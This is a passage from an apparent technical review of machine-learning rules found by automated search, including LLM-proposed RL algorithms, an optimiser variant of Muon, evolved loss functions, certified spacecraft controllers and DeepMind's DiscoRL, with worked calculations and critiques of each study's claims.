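Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, looked for less familiar algorithms. Their prompts prohibit the standard mechanisms, including separate critics and any target built from the network's own prediction of future reward. The language model rewrites one major mechanism of a program in 65% of cases and combines two programs in the rest. The selection of pairs to combine favours programs whose code differs.

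Each candidate trains on five tasks with five seeds, so one evaluation takes 25 training runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, or about 1,200 GPU-hours for a search of ten generations. The researchers ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. The best programs reached normalised scores of 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude. After the search, a language model suggests a range for every constant, and the values are sampled at random from those ranges.

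One of the two final rules, CG-FPD, trains the policy to copy a planner. It learns a compressed model of the environment, samples sequences of $H$ actions and scores each imagined outcome:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\gamma_t r_t + \lambda_s p_t\big) - \lambda_c C$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ reduces its weight if the episode has probably ended by then. The next term rewards survival, since $p_t$ is the predicted chance that the episode continues. The last one subtracts a penalty $C$ for inconsistent imagined states. After a few rounds of resampling near the best sequences, the rule averages their first actions:

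$$a^{\text{teach}} = \sum_i w_i\,a_0^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

The policy then learns to output $a^{\text{teach}}$. Discarding the later actions limits the damage from errors in the learned model, which grow with every imagined step. The formula can average two good actions into a bad one. If turning hard left (−1) and hard right (+1) both avoid an obstacle and score equally well, their average is to go straight ahead. Repeated resampling may prevent this by settling on one side first.

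CG-FPD did better than the standard algorithms on some tasks and much worse on others. On Swimmer, its average return was 248, compared with 95 for PPO, the best of the standard algorithms on that task. On Walker2d, it averaged 1,604, compared with 4,595 for SAC. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and performance often fell afterwards. The researchers tuned the constants of their rules after the search but describe no such tuning for the standard algorithms.

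They also tested whether looking only a few steps ahead holds CG-FPD back. Adding an estimate of later reward to the planner's score lowered peak performance on all three tasks tested, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, though results varied less between seeds. The lack of long-term estimates is therefore probably not what limits the rule, at least on these tasks. The test doesn't show which of the rule's existing parts make it work.

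### An optimiser for language-model training

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, a separate project from the similarly named system of Ma and colleagues, searched for optimisers for language models. Four language-model agents suggest hypotheses, write candidates, test them and review the results. The candidates are short programs built from a fixed set of operations. The winner, RS-MR, changes Muon as follows:

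$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\sigma\big(\cos(m_t,g_t)/\tau\big)$$

$$\tilde u_t = \frac{\text{polar}(\text{rownorm}(m_t))}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + 0.3\,\sigma\big(\text{rms}(m_t^2)/0.1\big)$$

$$U_t = s_t \cdot \sigma\big(\cos(\tilde u_t,g_t)/0.15\big)\cdot \tilde u_t$$

The polar operation is the core of Muon and makes the update equally strong in every direction that the matrix acts on. RS-MR first brings the rows of the momentum matrix to a similar size. It then divides by $\alpha_t$ and multiplies each block of the matrix by two gates, which depend on how well the momentum and the update agree with the current gradient. (The program also clips $\alpha_t$.)

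$\alpha_t$ is unlikely to prevent excessively large updates, although Li and colleagues describe it as damping that does so. The input to its sigmoid is never negative, so $\alpha_t$ lies between 1.15 and 1.3 before clipping. With momentum values around 0.01, already large for a language model, it is 1.150. Typical momentum values would have to be around 0.2 for it to reach even 1.2. In practice the damping is a constant that could be folded into the learning rate.

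The slow gate $s_t$ is supposed to favour blocks with a reliable history. With $\beta_1 = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.15$, the values in the paper's example program, a constant gradient gives a gate of 0.999. Pure noise still gives about 0.89, because the momentum includes the newest gradient and so always agrees with it somewhat. If the gradient reverses at every step, the older gradients nearly cancel, the newest one determines the momentum's direction, and the gate is again 0.999.

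On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte (lower is better) after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.8029 for Muon, and needed only 0.4% more memory for its state. The ten best evolved optimisers all beat Muon, and the top five differed by less than 0.0001. But the gates and $\alpha_t$ shrink the update, and the paper includes neither a learning-rate sweep nor an ablation of the parts, so some of the advantage may come from smaller steps. AdamW's result of 0.898 also looks too poor for a well-tuned baseline, since the gap between AdamW and Muon was much smaller in the careful comparison by Wen and colleagues. Li and colleagues leave explaining RS-MR's advantage over Muon to future work.

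### Rationales that don't match the code

The top scorer in the DiscoPOP search is called Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss, but its code computes an adaptive quantile and never uses it. The function does blend the logistic loss with another loss, and the weight on the logistic loss is the sigmoid of the variance of $\rho$ within a batch. Once that variance exceeds 5, the logistic loss gets more than 99% of the weight, and the function is nearly DPO with $\beta = 0.056$ instead of 0.05. Another candidate, the Adaptive Quantile Loss, does use its quantile, but the quantile can only vary between 0.495 and 0.505.

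GPT-4 also misread its own results. In the published log, it wrote that a loss scoring 7.71 had outperformed two others, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84. Two proposals later, it wrote that a loss scoring 7.74 had slightly improved on the baseline, which had scored 7.89. Its next ideas built on these mistakes. The search can still succeed because selection depends on the measured scores, but the log is a poor account of why the selected loss scored best.

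*RLDiscover* has similar cases. Comments in three of its four best DQN programs describe a new way of combining two critics as the main change, but the DQN trainer has only one critic, so that code never runs. The best PPO program for the Hopper task has an entropy term with the wrong sign, so it discourages random actions, whereas the standard term encourages them. The program still beat its starting point by 84%.

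Sygkounas and colleagues expand the rule name CG-FPD as Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation in one part of their paper and as Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation in another. The rule refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, which the prompt had explicitly ruled out.

However, people found all these discrepancies by reading the code, which would have been impossible with a network's weights. Reading can also help improve a search. On Ant, where SAC had its smallest percentage gain among the Gymnasium locomotion tasks (1.4%), three of the winning program's five functions were unchanged. The researchers concluded that the search had explored too little. Restarting from stronger code led to a gain of 27%, although this was a single retry and could have been luck.

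### When many searches agree

Robust critic losses such as Huber appear in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, all five PPO programs, and the three DQN programs with a changed loss. *RLDiscover* treats this as independent rediscovery, but the searches all used a language model whose training data very probably described these losses. The same applies to the logarithmic encoding of observations found in 11 SAC programs, which the DreamerV3 algorithm used in 2023. Agreement between searches may reflect what the model tends to generate as much as what works.

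Removing one mechanism at a time from the winning programs would help to separate these explanations, but *RLDiscover* instead ablates parts of the search procedure. Its transfer tests show that whole programs can be useful elsewhere, but not how much of the benefit comes from a robust loss.

### Constants, schedules and state

None of these studies measured how code length or the number of constants grew during the search, so we can only compare the finished rules with the hand-written ones they replaced.

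| Rule | Hand-written counterpart | Added constants | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | DPO | 1, which people introduced | none |
| Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss | DPO | 4, only one of which has an effect | none |
| Walker's critic loss | squared error | at least 4 | 2 running averages |
| RS-MR | Muon | 6 | 1 gate per block |

How the parts interact matters more than the number of constants. Each line of the walker's critic loss is simple, but $\delta$ depends on past errors, and those errors depend on the loss and on the critic's target. The target changes with training progress and with the critics' disagreement, while a decaying exploration bonus alters the rewards. A system of update equations can describe this exactly, as it does for Adam's two averages, but no single formula gives the penalty for an error of a certain size, because the penalty depends on what happened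 earlier in the run. Predicting the course of a run requires a simulation or the kind of dynamical analysis researchers have used on recurrent optimisers.

Even the people who wrote up the program had trouble summarising it. *RLDiscover* describes the walker's schedule in one passage as starting from the larger of the two critics' estimates and moving towards the smaller, while its component-by-component list describes the critic's target as starting from the mean of the two. Both descriptions may be right if they refer to different functions in the program, but a reader would have to check the code to find out.

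## Restricting the search so that the result stays readable

Each line of code from a language model can be clear even when nobody can summarise the rule that the code implements. Researchers can limit what the search can find instead of untangling such rules afterwards.

| Restriction | Fixed in advance | Left to the search | What people can read or prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, meaningful inputs | the variables the rule receives | any function of them | a plot, if there are one or two inputs; independence from everything else | no use of variables the designer left out |
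| Built-in conditions | properties that hold for all weights | the weights | those properties, but not the whole rule | useful rules that break a condition |
| Parametric family | the formula | its coefficients | minima, slopes and limits | every other shape |
| Size limit on trees or programs | the operators and the maximum size | structure and constants | the whole rule | rules that need more terms |
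| Certificates | the form of the rule and of its proof | the numbers in both | the stated property | good rules with no proof of that form |

Searches can combine these. The 2022 drift network, for example, had only two underlying inputs and an architecture that enforced the drift conditions.

### Few inputs with known meanings

A rule can depend only on its inputs, so keeping the list of inputs short makes it possible to prove some of the rule's properties without examining its weights. For example, the code around the drift network normalises the advantages first, so multiplying every advantage in a batch by ten does not change the penalty.

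*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that play repeated two-action games. The learned rule is a recurrent network, but it reads only the agent's own experience and payoff matrix. It also runs twice, once with the names of the two actions swapped, and averages the results. The rule changes the log-odds of choosing one action over the other, so swapping the names reverses the sign. If $g(x)$ is the network's output and $Sx$ is the input with the names swapped, the update is

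$$u(x) = \tfrac12\big[g(x) - g(Sx)\big]$$

If the network outputs 0.3 for $x$ and −0.1 for $Sx$, the update is 0.2 under one naming and −0.2 under the other, which is the same change in behaviour. This works for any weights, but we learn nothing else from it about what the network does.

The drawback of restricting the search is that the designer has to know which variables matter. The 2022 drift network did not take the remaining training time as an input, and Jackson and colleagues later found that adding this input completely changes the learned rule.

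### Mirror maps and the guarantees they carry

Alfano, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent*, searched a family in which every member comes with a convergence theorem. As in mirror learning, a penalty limits each policy change, but here a convex function called the mirror map determines it. In their version, a single increasing curve $\phi$ defines the mirror map. As long as the new probabilities are positive, the update is

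$$\phi^{-1}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\big) = \phi^{-1}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big) + \eta\, Q(a) + \lambda$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The usual choice, negative entropy, has $\phi^{-1}(x) = \log x$. Another standard choice, the squared distance, has $\phi^{-1}(x) = x$. Take two actions worth 1 and 0, with $\eta = 0.5$:

| Probability of the better action | After one update, negative entropy | After one update, squared distance |
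|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.26 |

Raising the rare action's probability above one half takes ten updates with negative entropy and two with squared distance. The shape of one curve therefore shows how quickly the agent can return to an action it has almost stopped choosing.

For small gridworlds, Alfano and colleagues represented $\phi^{-1}$ by a network with 126 hidden units. Its weights are non-negative and its activation functions are increasing, so its output can't decrease as its input grows. They added $ax + b\log x$ to the output so that the search could reach both standard choices. For larger tasks they used a form that needs less computation, a chain of straight segments where the search sets only each segment's width. People can read such a curve from a plot, even when it has no short formula.

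The learned map outperformed negative entropy in every gridworld tested. Maps learned on control tasks and MinAtar games also outperformed it, and they transferred well to one another's tasks. But the search used a fixed learning rate, and multiplying a mirror map by a constant has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by that constant. So the comparison is fair only if negative entropy had a well-tuned learning rate.

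The theorem did not help to choose among the maps. It bounds the remaining gap to the best policy by a term that shrinks with training plus an error floor of

$$\frac{4\,\max|\hat Q - Q|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which depends on the errors in the value estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, but an error of only 0.01 already gives a floor of 400. The learned map reached the highest value in the gridworlds and had the worst theoretical floor. Another result in the paper was more useful. It limits how much an update can reduce performance according to how far the policy moves, and in the experiments smaller policy changes did go with smoother improvement.

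Researchers have since applied learned mirror maps to language models. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train neural mirror maps for mathematical reasoning and code generation. It describes hand-designed penalties as simple and interpretable but possibly unsuited to a particular task.

### A polynomial loss with eight coefficients

Fixing the whole formula makes the result easier to read. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, call their method TaylorGLO. It searches the cubic polynomial losses behind their theory of regularisation. For a label $y$ and a prediction $p$, and without the parameters that don't affect the gradient, the loss is

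$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\theta_2 z_i + \tfrac12\theta_3 z_i^2 + \tfrac16\theta_4 z_i^3 + \theta_5 u_i z_i + \tfrac12\theta_6 u_i z_i^2 + \tfrac12\theta_7 u_i^2 z_i\right]$$

with $u_i = y_i - \theta_0$ and $z_i = p_i - \theta_1$. An evolution strategy adjusts the eight numbers $\theta_0$ to $\theta_7$. Such a loss is smooth, never becomes infinite, and needs only addition and multiplication. *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (2020) uses the same eight-parameter form because a short list of numbers is easy to tune.

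The paper's appendix gives the best loss found on handwritten digits as 11.9039, −4.0240, 6.9796, 8.5834, −1.6677, 11.6064, 12.6684 and −3.4674. These numbers mean little as they stand. The polynomial is centred on a label of 11.9 and a prediction of −4.0, although labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1. But we can substitute the two possible labels and use the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $p$ for the probability of the correct class and $q$ for that of each wrong class, we get

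$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\left[68.1\,p^2 - 102.1\,p + 0.28\,p^3 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}\big(74.5\,q^2 + 0.28\,q^3\big)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Only four numbers matter, because both cubic terms share a coefficient, and one of the four only sets the overall scale. Completing the square turns the first two terms into $68.1(p - 0.75)^2$. Since the cubic terms are tiny, the evolved loss is almost exactly the squared error multiplied by about 70, with a target of 0.75 instead of 1 for the correct class.

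With two classes the cubic terms combine into a quadratic, and the loss is exactly a parabola, $71.7(p - 0.878)^2$ plus a constant. With ten classes, its minimum is at 0.77 for the correct class and 0.025 for each wrong one. Like Baikal, it discourages full confidence. The upward push on the correct class's raw score, with the wrong classes equally likely and the factor $1/n$ left out, shows how it differs from cross-entropy:

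| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Evolved polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.3 |

When the model is badly wrong about an example, the gradient is barely larger than under cross-entropy, but when the model is uncertain, it is about 20 times as large. At the start of training, when $p$ is about 0.1, the gradient is ten times as large, so part of any advantage may again come from larger steps.

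The family also excludes cross-entropy, because $-\log p$ becomes infinite at $p = 0$ and no polynomial does. A cubic approximation of $-\log p$ around $p = 0.5$ has a slope of −5.9 at $p = 0.01$, where the true slope is −100.

A fixed formula lets the search reject some candidates by calculation alone. A loss that fails Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's condition for learning gets a score of zero before any model trains with it. The loss above passes the most basic check because its push on the correct class is positive when all ten probabilities are equal.

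### Size limits on formulas and programs

Expression trees do not fix the equation's structure in advance, and a size limit or penalty keeps the equation short. A simple penalty subtracts a constant from the score for every node. At 0.001 per node, an extra 20-node term is kept only if it raises accuracy by more than two percentage points. Whoever runs the search has to choose this constant, which determines how much accuracy they will give up for a more readable equation.

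Limiting the depth of an expression tree only loosely limits its size, because a tree of two-argument operations can have 15 nodes at depth 3 and about two million at depth 20. Finkelstein and Brum fix the depth of their update rules and build them from the ingredients of mainstream optimisers, so that the equations stay compact. But they cite an earlier study in which rules of depth 20 to 30 learned better on linearly separable tasks, which suggests that a tight limit can exclude good rules.

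Trees are also harder to search than polynomials because a small edit to a tree can change the loss drastically, while a small change to a polynomial's coefficients changes it only slightly. For example, deleting the minus sign from $-y\log p$ removes one node, and the resulting loss trains a model to avoid the right answer. A strict size limit would also remove some of the redundant statements that evolution builds on.

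A short result may still be hard to explain. DQNReg fits on one line, yet it has two competing explanations.

### Candidates that carry a proof

A search can also accept only candidates that come with a proof. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) applies this to spacecraft controllers. It doesn't cover loss functions or optimisers, but it includes an unusually clean test of what happens when proof is part of the search.

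Each candidate consists of a control law and a certificate, a function $V$ that measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal. For docking, the thrust is $u = Kz$, where $z$ contains position and velocity, and the certificate is $V(z) = z^\top P z$ with $P = LL^\top$. A language model or random mutation proposes only the numbers in $K$ and $L$. A checker then tests, in exact arithmetic, whether $V$ shrinks by at least a factor $\rho$ at every step.

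The same reasoning applies when the state is a single number. Suppose the state follows $z_{t+1} = 1.1z_t + u_t$, which drifts away from the goal at 0 without control, and the search returns $u = -0.6z$ and $V = z^2$. Then $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t$, and $V$ falls by a factor of 4 per step. From a distance of 1, the state is within 0.02 of the goal after six steps and stays there. The same is true of every start within that distance, and no simulation is needed to show it.

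The full certificates prove more:

- In docking, the spacecraft reaches the target from each planned starting point within $N$ one-second steps, stays there, and obeys a speed limit throughout. A typical design from one of the best language models has $N = 38$.
- In pursuit of a moving target, a bound on the distance holds for every strategy the target could use with limited thrust.
- In attitude control, $V$ decreases from every state in a stated region.

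For the best run of each method, the proof checker Lean also verified the stated properties.

In the matched test, Jain and colleagues ran two docking searches with the same simulated objective, the same random mutations and the same 20 starting populations. One search reserved half its surviving places for certified designs. That search produced 515 certified designs out of 10,120 new ones, and the other produced none. The researchers then looked for new certificates for 9,399 plausible controllers from the second search and found them for two. Controllers without a certificate aren't necessarily unsafe. Proofs were very hard to add afterwards in this test, though people did manage it for Lion.

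The guarantees apply to the model of the spacecraft, and in the main docking test that model had unlimited thrust. In the pursuit task, the ranking of the best designs changed when the researchers used a different method for advancing the equations in time. In attitude control, a hand-tuned law was certified for errors of up to 126.9°, compared with 105.2° for the best median from any search. The researchers also warn that an explicit formula doesn't by itself make a complex system easy to understand.

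Certifying an optimiser this way would require a mathematical model of the losses it will minimise. For one parameter with a quadratic loss of curvature $h$, gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance $x$ from the minimum by $1 - \alpha h$. If $h$ is always between 1 and 100, $V = x^2$ is a valid certificate for any positive $\alpha$ below 0.02. Nobody can state such limits in advance for the loss of a large neural network, so the proof would cover only a simplified problem.

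### DiscoRL, a rule left as a neural network

Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite approach with DiscoRL. On *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that they used a neural network because it "can be much more flexible than simple mathematical equations".

The network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent moves its outputs towards those targets. During meta-training, many agents use the same network to learn in different environments, and backpropagation through their updates adjusts the network to increase their rewards.

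Some of the predictions have a known meaning, such as the value of an action. Another 600 numbers have no assigned meaning, and meta-training determines what they represent. DiscoRL does restrict the network's inputs, which include the agent's predictions but not the game screen, so the same rule can train agents with different observations, actions and architectures.

Oh and colleagues trained a version called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then trained Disco103 on 103 environments by adding those from ProcGen and DMLab-30. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent study that reused the method, reports that individual agents ran for 20 to 200 million steps. Disco57 reached its best reported rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 cores for 60 hours, or 122,880 core-hours.

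Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the state of the art or was competitive with it on several demanding benchmarks. Disco57 worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30 without having trained on them. They also tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were also unseen during training. Performance improved with the number and diversity of training environments.

Gaspard tested Disco103 under conditions very different from the original ones, with small agents, simple inputs instead of images, and 4 million steps per agent. DQN scored higher on four of the six tasks, and Disco103 scored higher on Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389). These scores don't contradict the original results, but they show that the rule isn't best in every setting.

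### What people have learned about DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues analysed the predictions that had no assigned meaning and found that they contained information about events in the moderately near future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy. Their analysis shows what the agent learns to predict, but not how the network turns predictions into targets.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the update machinery of Disco103 "an uninspected black box". Disco103 has a memory that lasts for an agent's whole training run, and Luo studied it by resetting, freezing and replacing its contents. On Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, agents learned well with rewards multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so the memory helps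 Disco103 cope with small rewards.

Next, Luo gave new agents the memory of agents that had trained with different rewards. When rewards were 0.001 times their normal size, agents given memory from training at 1,000 times the normal size scored 0.02 out of about 1 if that memory stayed fixed, but 0.53 if it could adapt. Agents given memory from training at the right scale scored 0.93 even when it stayed fixed. On a larger version of Catch, freezing an agent's own memory after 400 updates gave a score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for constant resets.

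These interventions suggest that an important part of the memory acts like a calibration that the rule sets early and needs to change only if conditions change. An equation for Disco103 would need a variable with that role. The drift network's penalty needs no such variable because its designers normalised the advantages by hand.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no equation for DiscoRL. The number of inputs would be a severe problem for symbolic regression. Goldie and colleagues gave up on recurrent rules because of 380 variables, and DiscoRL's unlabelled predictions alone number 600. Researchers would also have to work out what those predictions mean before a formula containing them could explain anything.

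### Does restriction cost performance?

Few experiments change only the restriction on the search. For loss functions, the closest comparison is on handwritten digits, where Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used the same network and learning rate for their polynomials as for their earlier trees.

| Loss | Accuracy | Partial training runs in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.99% | none |
| Best tree (BaikalCMA) | 99.47% | 11,120 |
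| Best polynomial | 99.51% | 448 |

The restricted family did slightly better with 4% of the search effort. But the search algorithms also differed, partly because of the restriction, since the evolution strategy needs a list of continuous numbers. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also tried second- and fourth-order polynomials and found only small differences from the third-order ones, so raising the order helped little.

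The polynomials' gains over cross-entropy varied with the model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 92.7% with AllCNN-C, but only from 91.5% to 91.7% with a PreResNet. With one WideResNet, it fell from 95.6% to 95.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

For mirror maps, fixing the curve to negative entropy did reduce performance, although the doubt about learning rates still applies. That study didn't compare the learned maps with a penalty that was free of the mirror-map conditions, so it is unknown how much the guarantee itself reduces performance, if at all. The docking test measured how many designs had certificates, not how well the controllers performed.

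No matched comparison exists between DiscoRL and Discovered Policy Optimisation, which differ in their tasks, agents, use of stored experience and meta-training. Their compute use is also hard to compare. The drift network's meta-training used about 645 billion simulated steps, nearly 20 times as many as Disco57's, but each step took little compute because the simulator was fast.

The trade-off probably depends largely on how much compute is available. In 2022, Lu and colleagues observed that searches with minimal built-in structure had not yet outperformed hand-made algorithms. DiscoRL did so in 2025 with a very large amount of compute. Gaspard repeated the process from random weights with 616 GPU-hours and 16 randomly generated games, and the resulting rule improved greatly on its starting point but lost to DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Restrictions save a small search from rediscovering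 what people already know, but they may prevent a search with enough compute and varied tasks from finding the best rules.

### Do simple forms generalise better?

A rule with four effective numbers is less able to overfit its training tasks than a network with thousands of weights. Learned mirror maps transfer between control tasks and games, which is consistent with this argument. The case for short formulas in physics is also consistent with it, since the true law there is often short.

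For training rules, though, there is little evidence that short formulas generalise better than neural networks. Goldie and colleagues found little sign that formulas outperform the networks they came from in this respect, and several of EvoMAL's symbolic losses failed to transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Even a short formula can have constants that suit only one task. DiscoRL is the strongest counterexample, because its rule is a large recurrent network that generalised to unseen domains, and did so better after training on more environments. Variety in the training tasks may matter more for generalisation than the length of the rule.

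*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) provides another example, from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-written multi-agent version of PPO, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The two systems also differ in network size and in their use of stored experience, so the update rule may not fully explain the higher score.

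### Readable rules with unpredictable results

A formula describes one update, while a training run consists of thousands of updates, each starting from the result of the last. Consider gradient descent on the loss $(x^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at 1 and −1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,(x_t^3 - x_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, runs that start at 0.5 and 0.500001 both settle at 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the rule becomes $x_{t+1} = 3x_t - 2x_t^3$. Substituting $x_t = \sqrt2\cos\omega_t$ gives $x_{t+1} = -\sqrt2\cos 3\omega_t$, so each step triples any difference in the angle $\omega$. After 13 steps, the difference in angle between the two runs has grown more than a million times, and their positions are unrelated. We can solve the rule exactly, but we can't predict the run unless we know the starting point with extreme precision.

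Practitioners normally avoid such large learning rates, but real training runs can also depend heavily on their starting points. When Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained networks on a tenth of the handwritten digits, only four of ten runs with cross-entropy, a one-line loss, succeeded.

The system around a loss function also affects performance. Luo compared how Disco103 and DQN recover when the actions in Catch suddenly reverse. Disco103 led by 0.52 on a normalised score when DQN stored its usual 100,000 past steps, but DQN led by 0.09 when Luo reduced this store to match Disco103's. DQN's loss was the same in both tests. In another experiment, A2C, a hand-written algorithm, scored 0.996 on Catch. Its score fell to 0.001 when Luo hid the signal that marks the end of a game, and recovered to 0.992 with an artificial signal every 29 steps.

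A formula is more useful for finding limits that hold on every path. Lion's weight decay keeps every parameter within a known range for any sequence of gradients, and the docking certificates work similarly. Even the chaotic rule has such a limit, since a run that starts between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ never leaves that interval.
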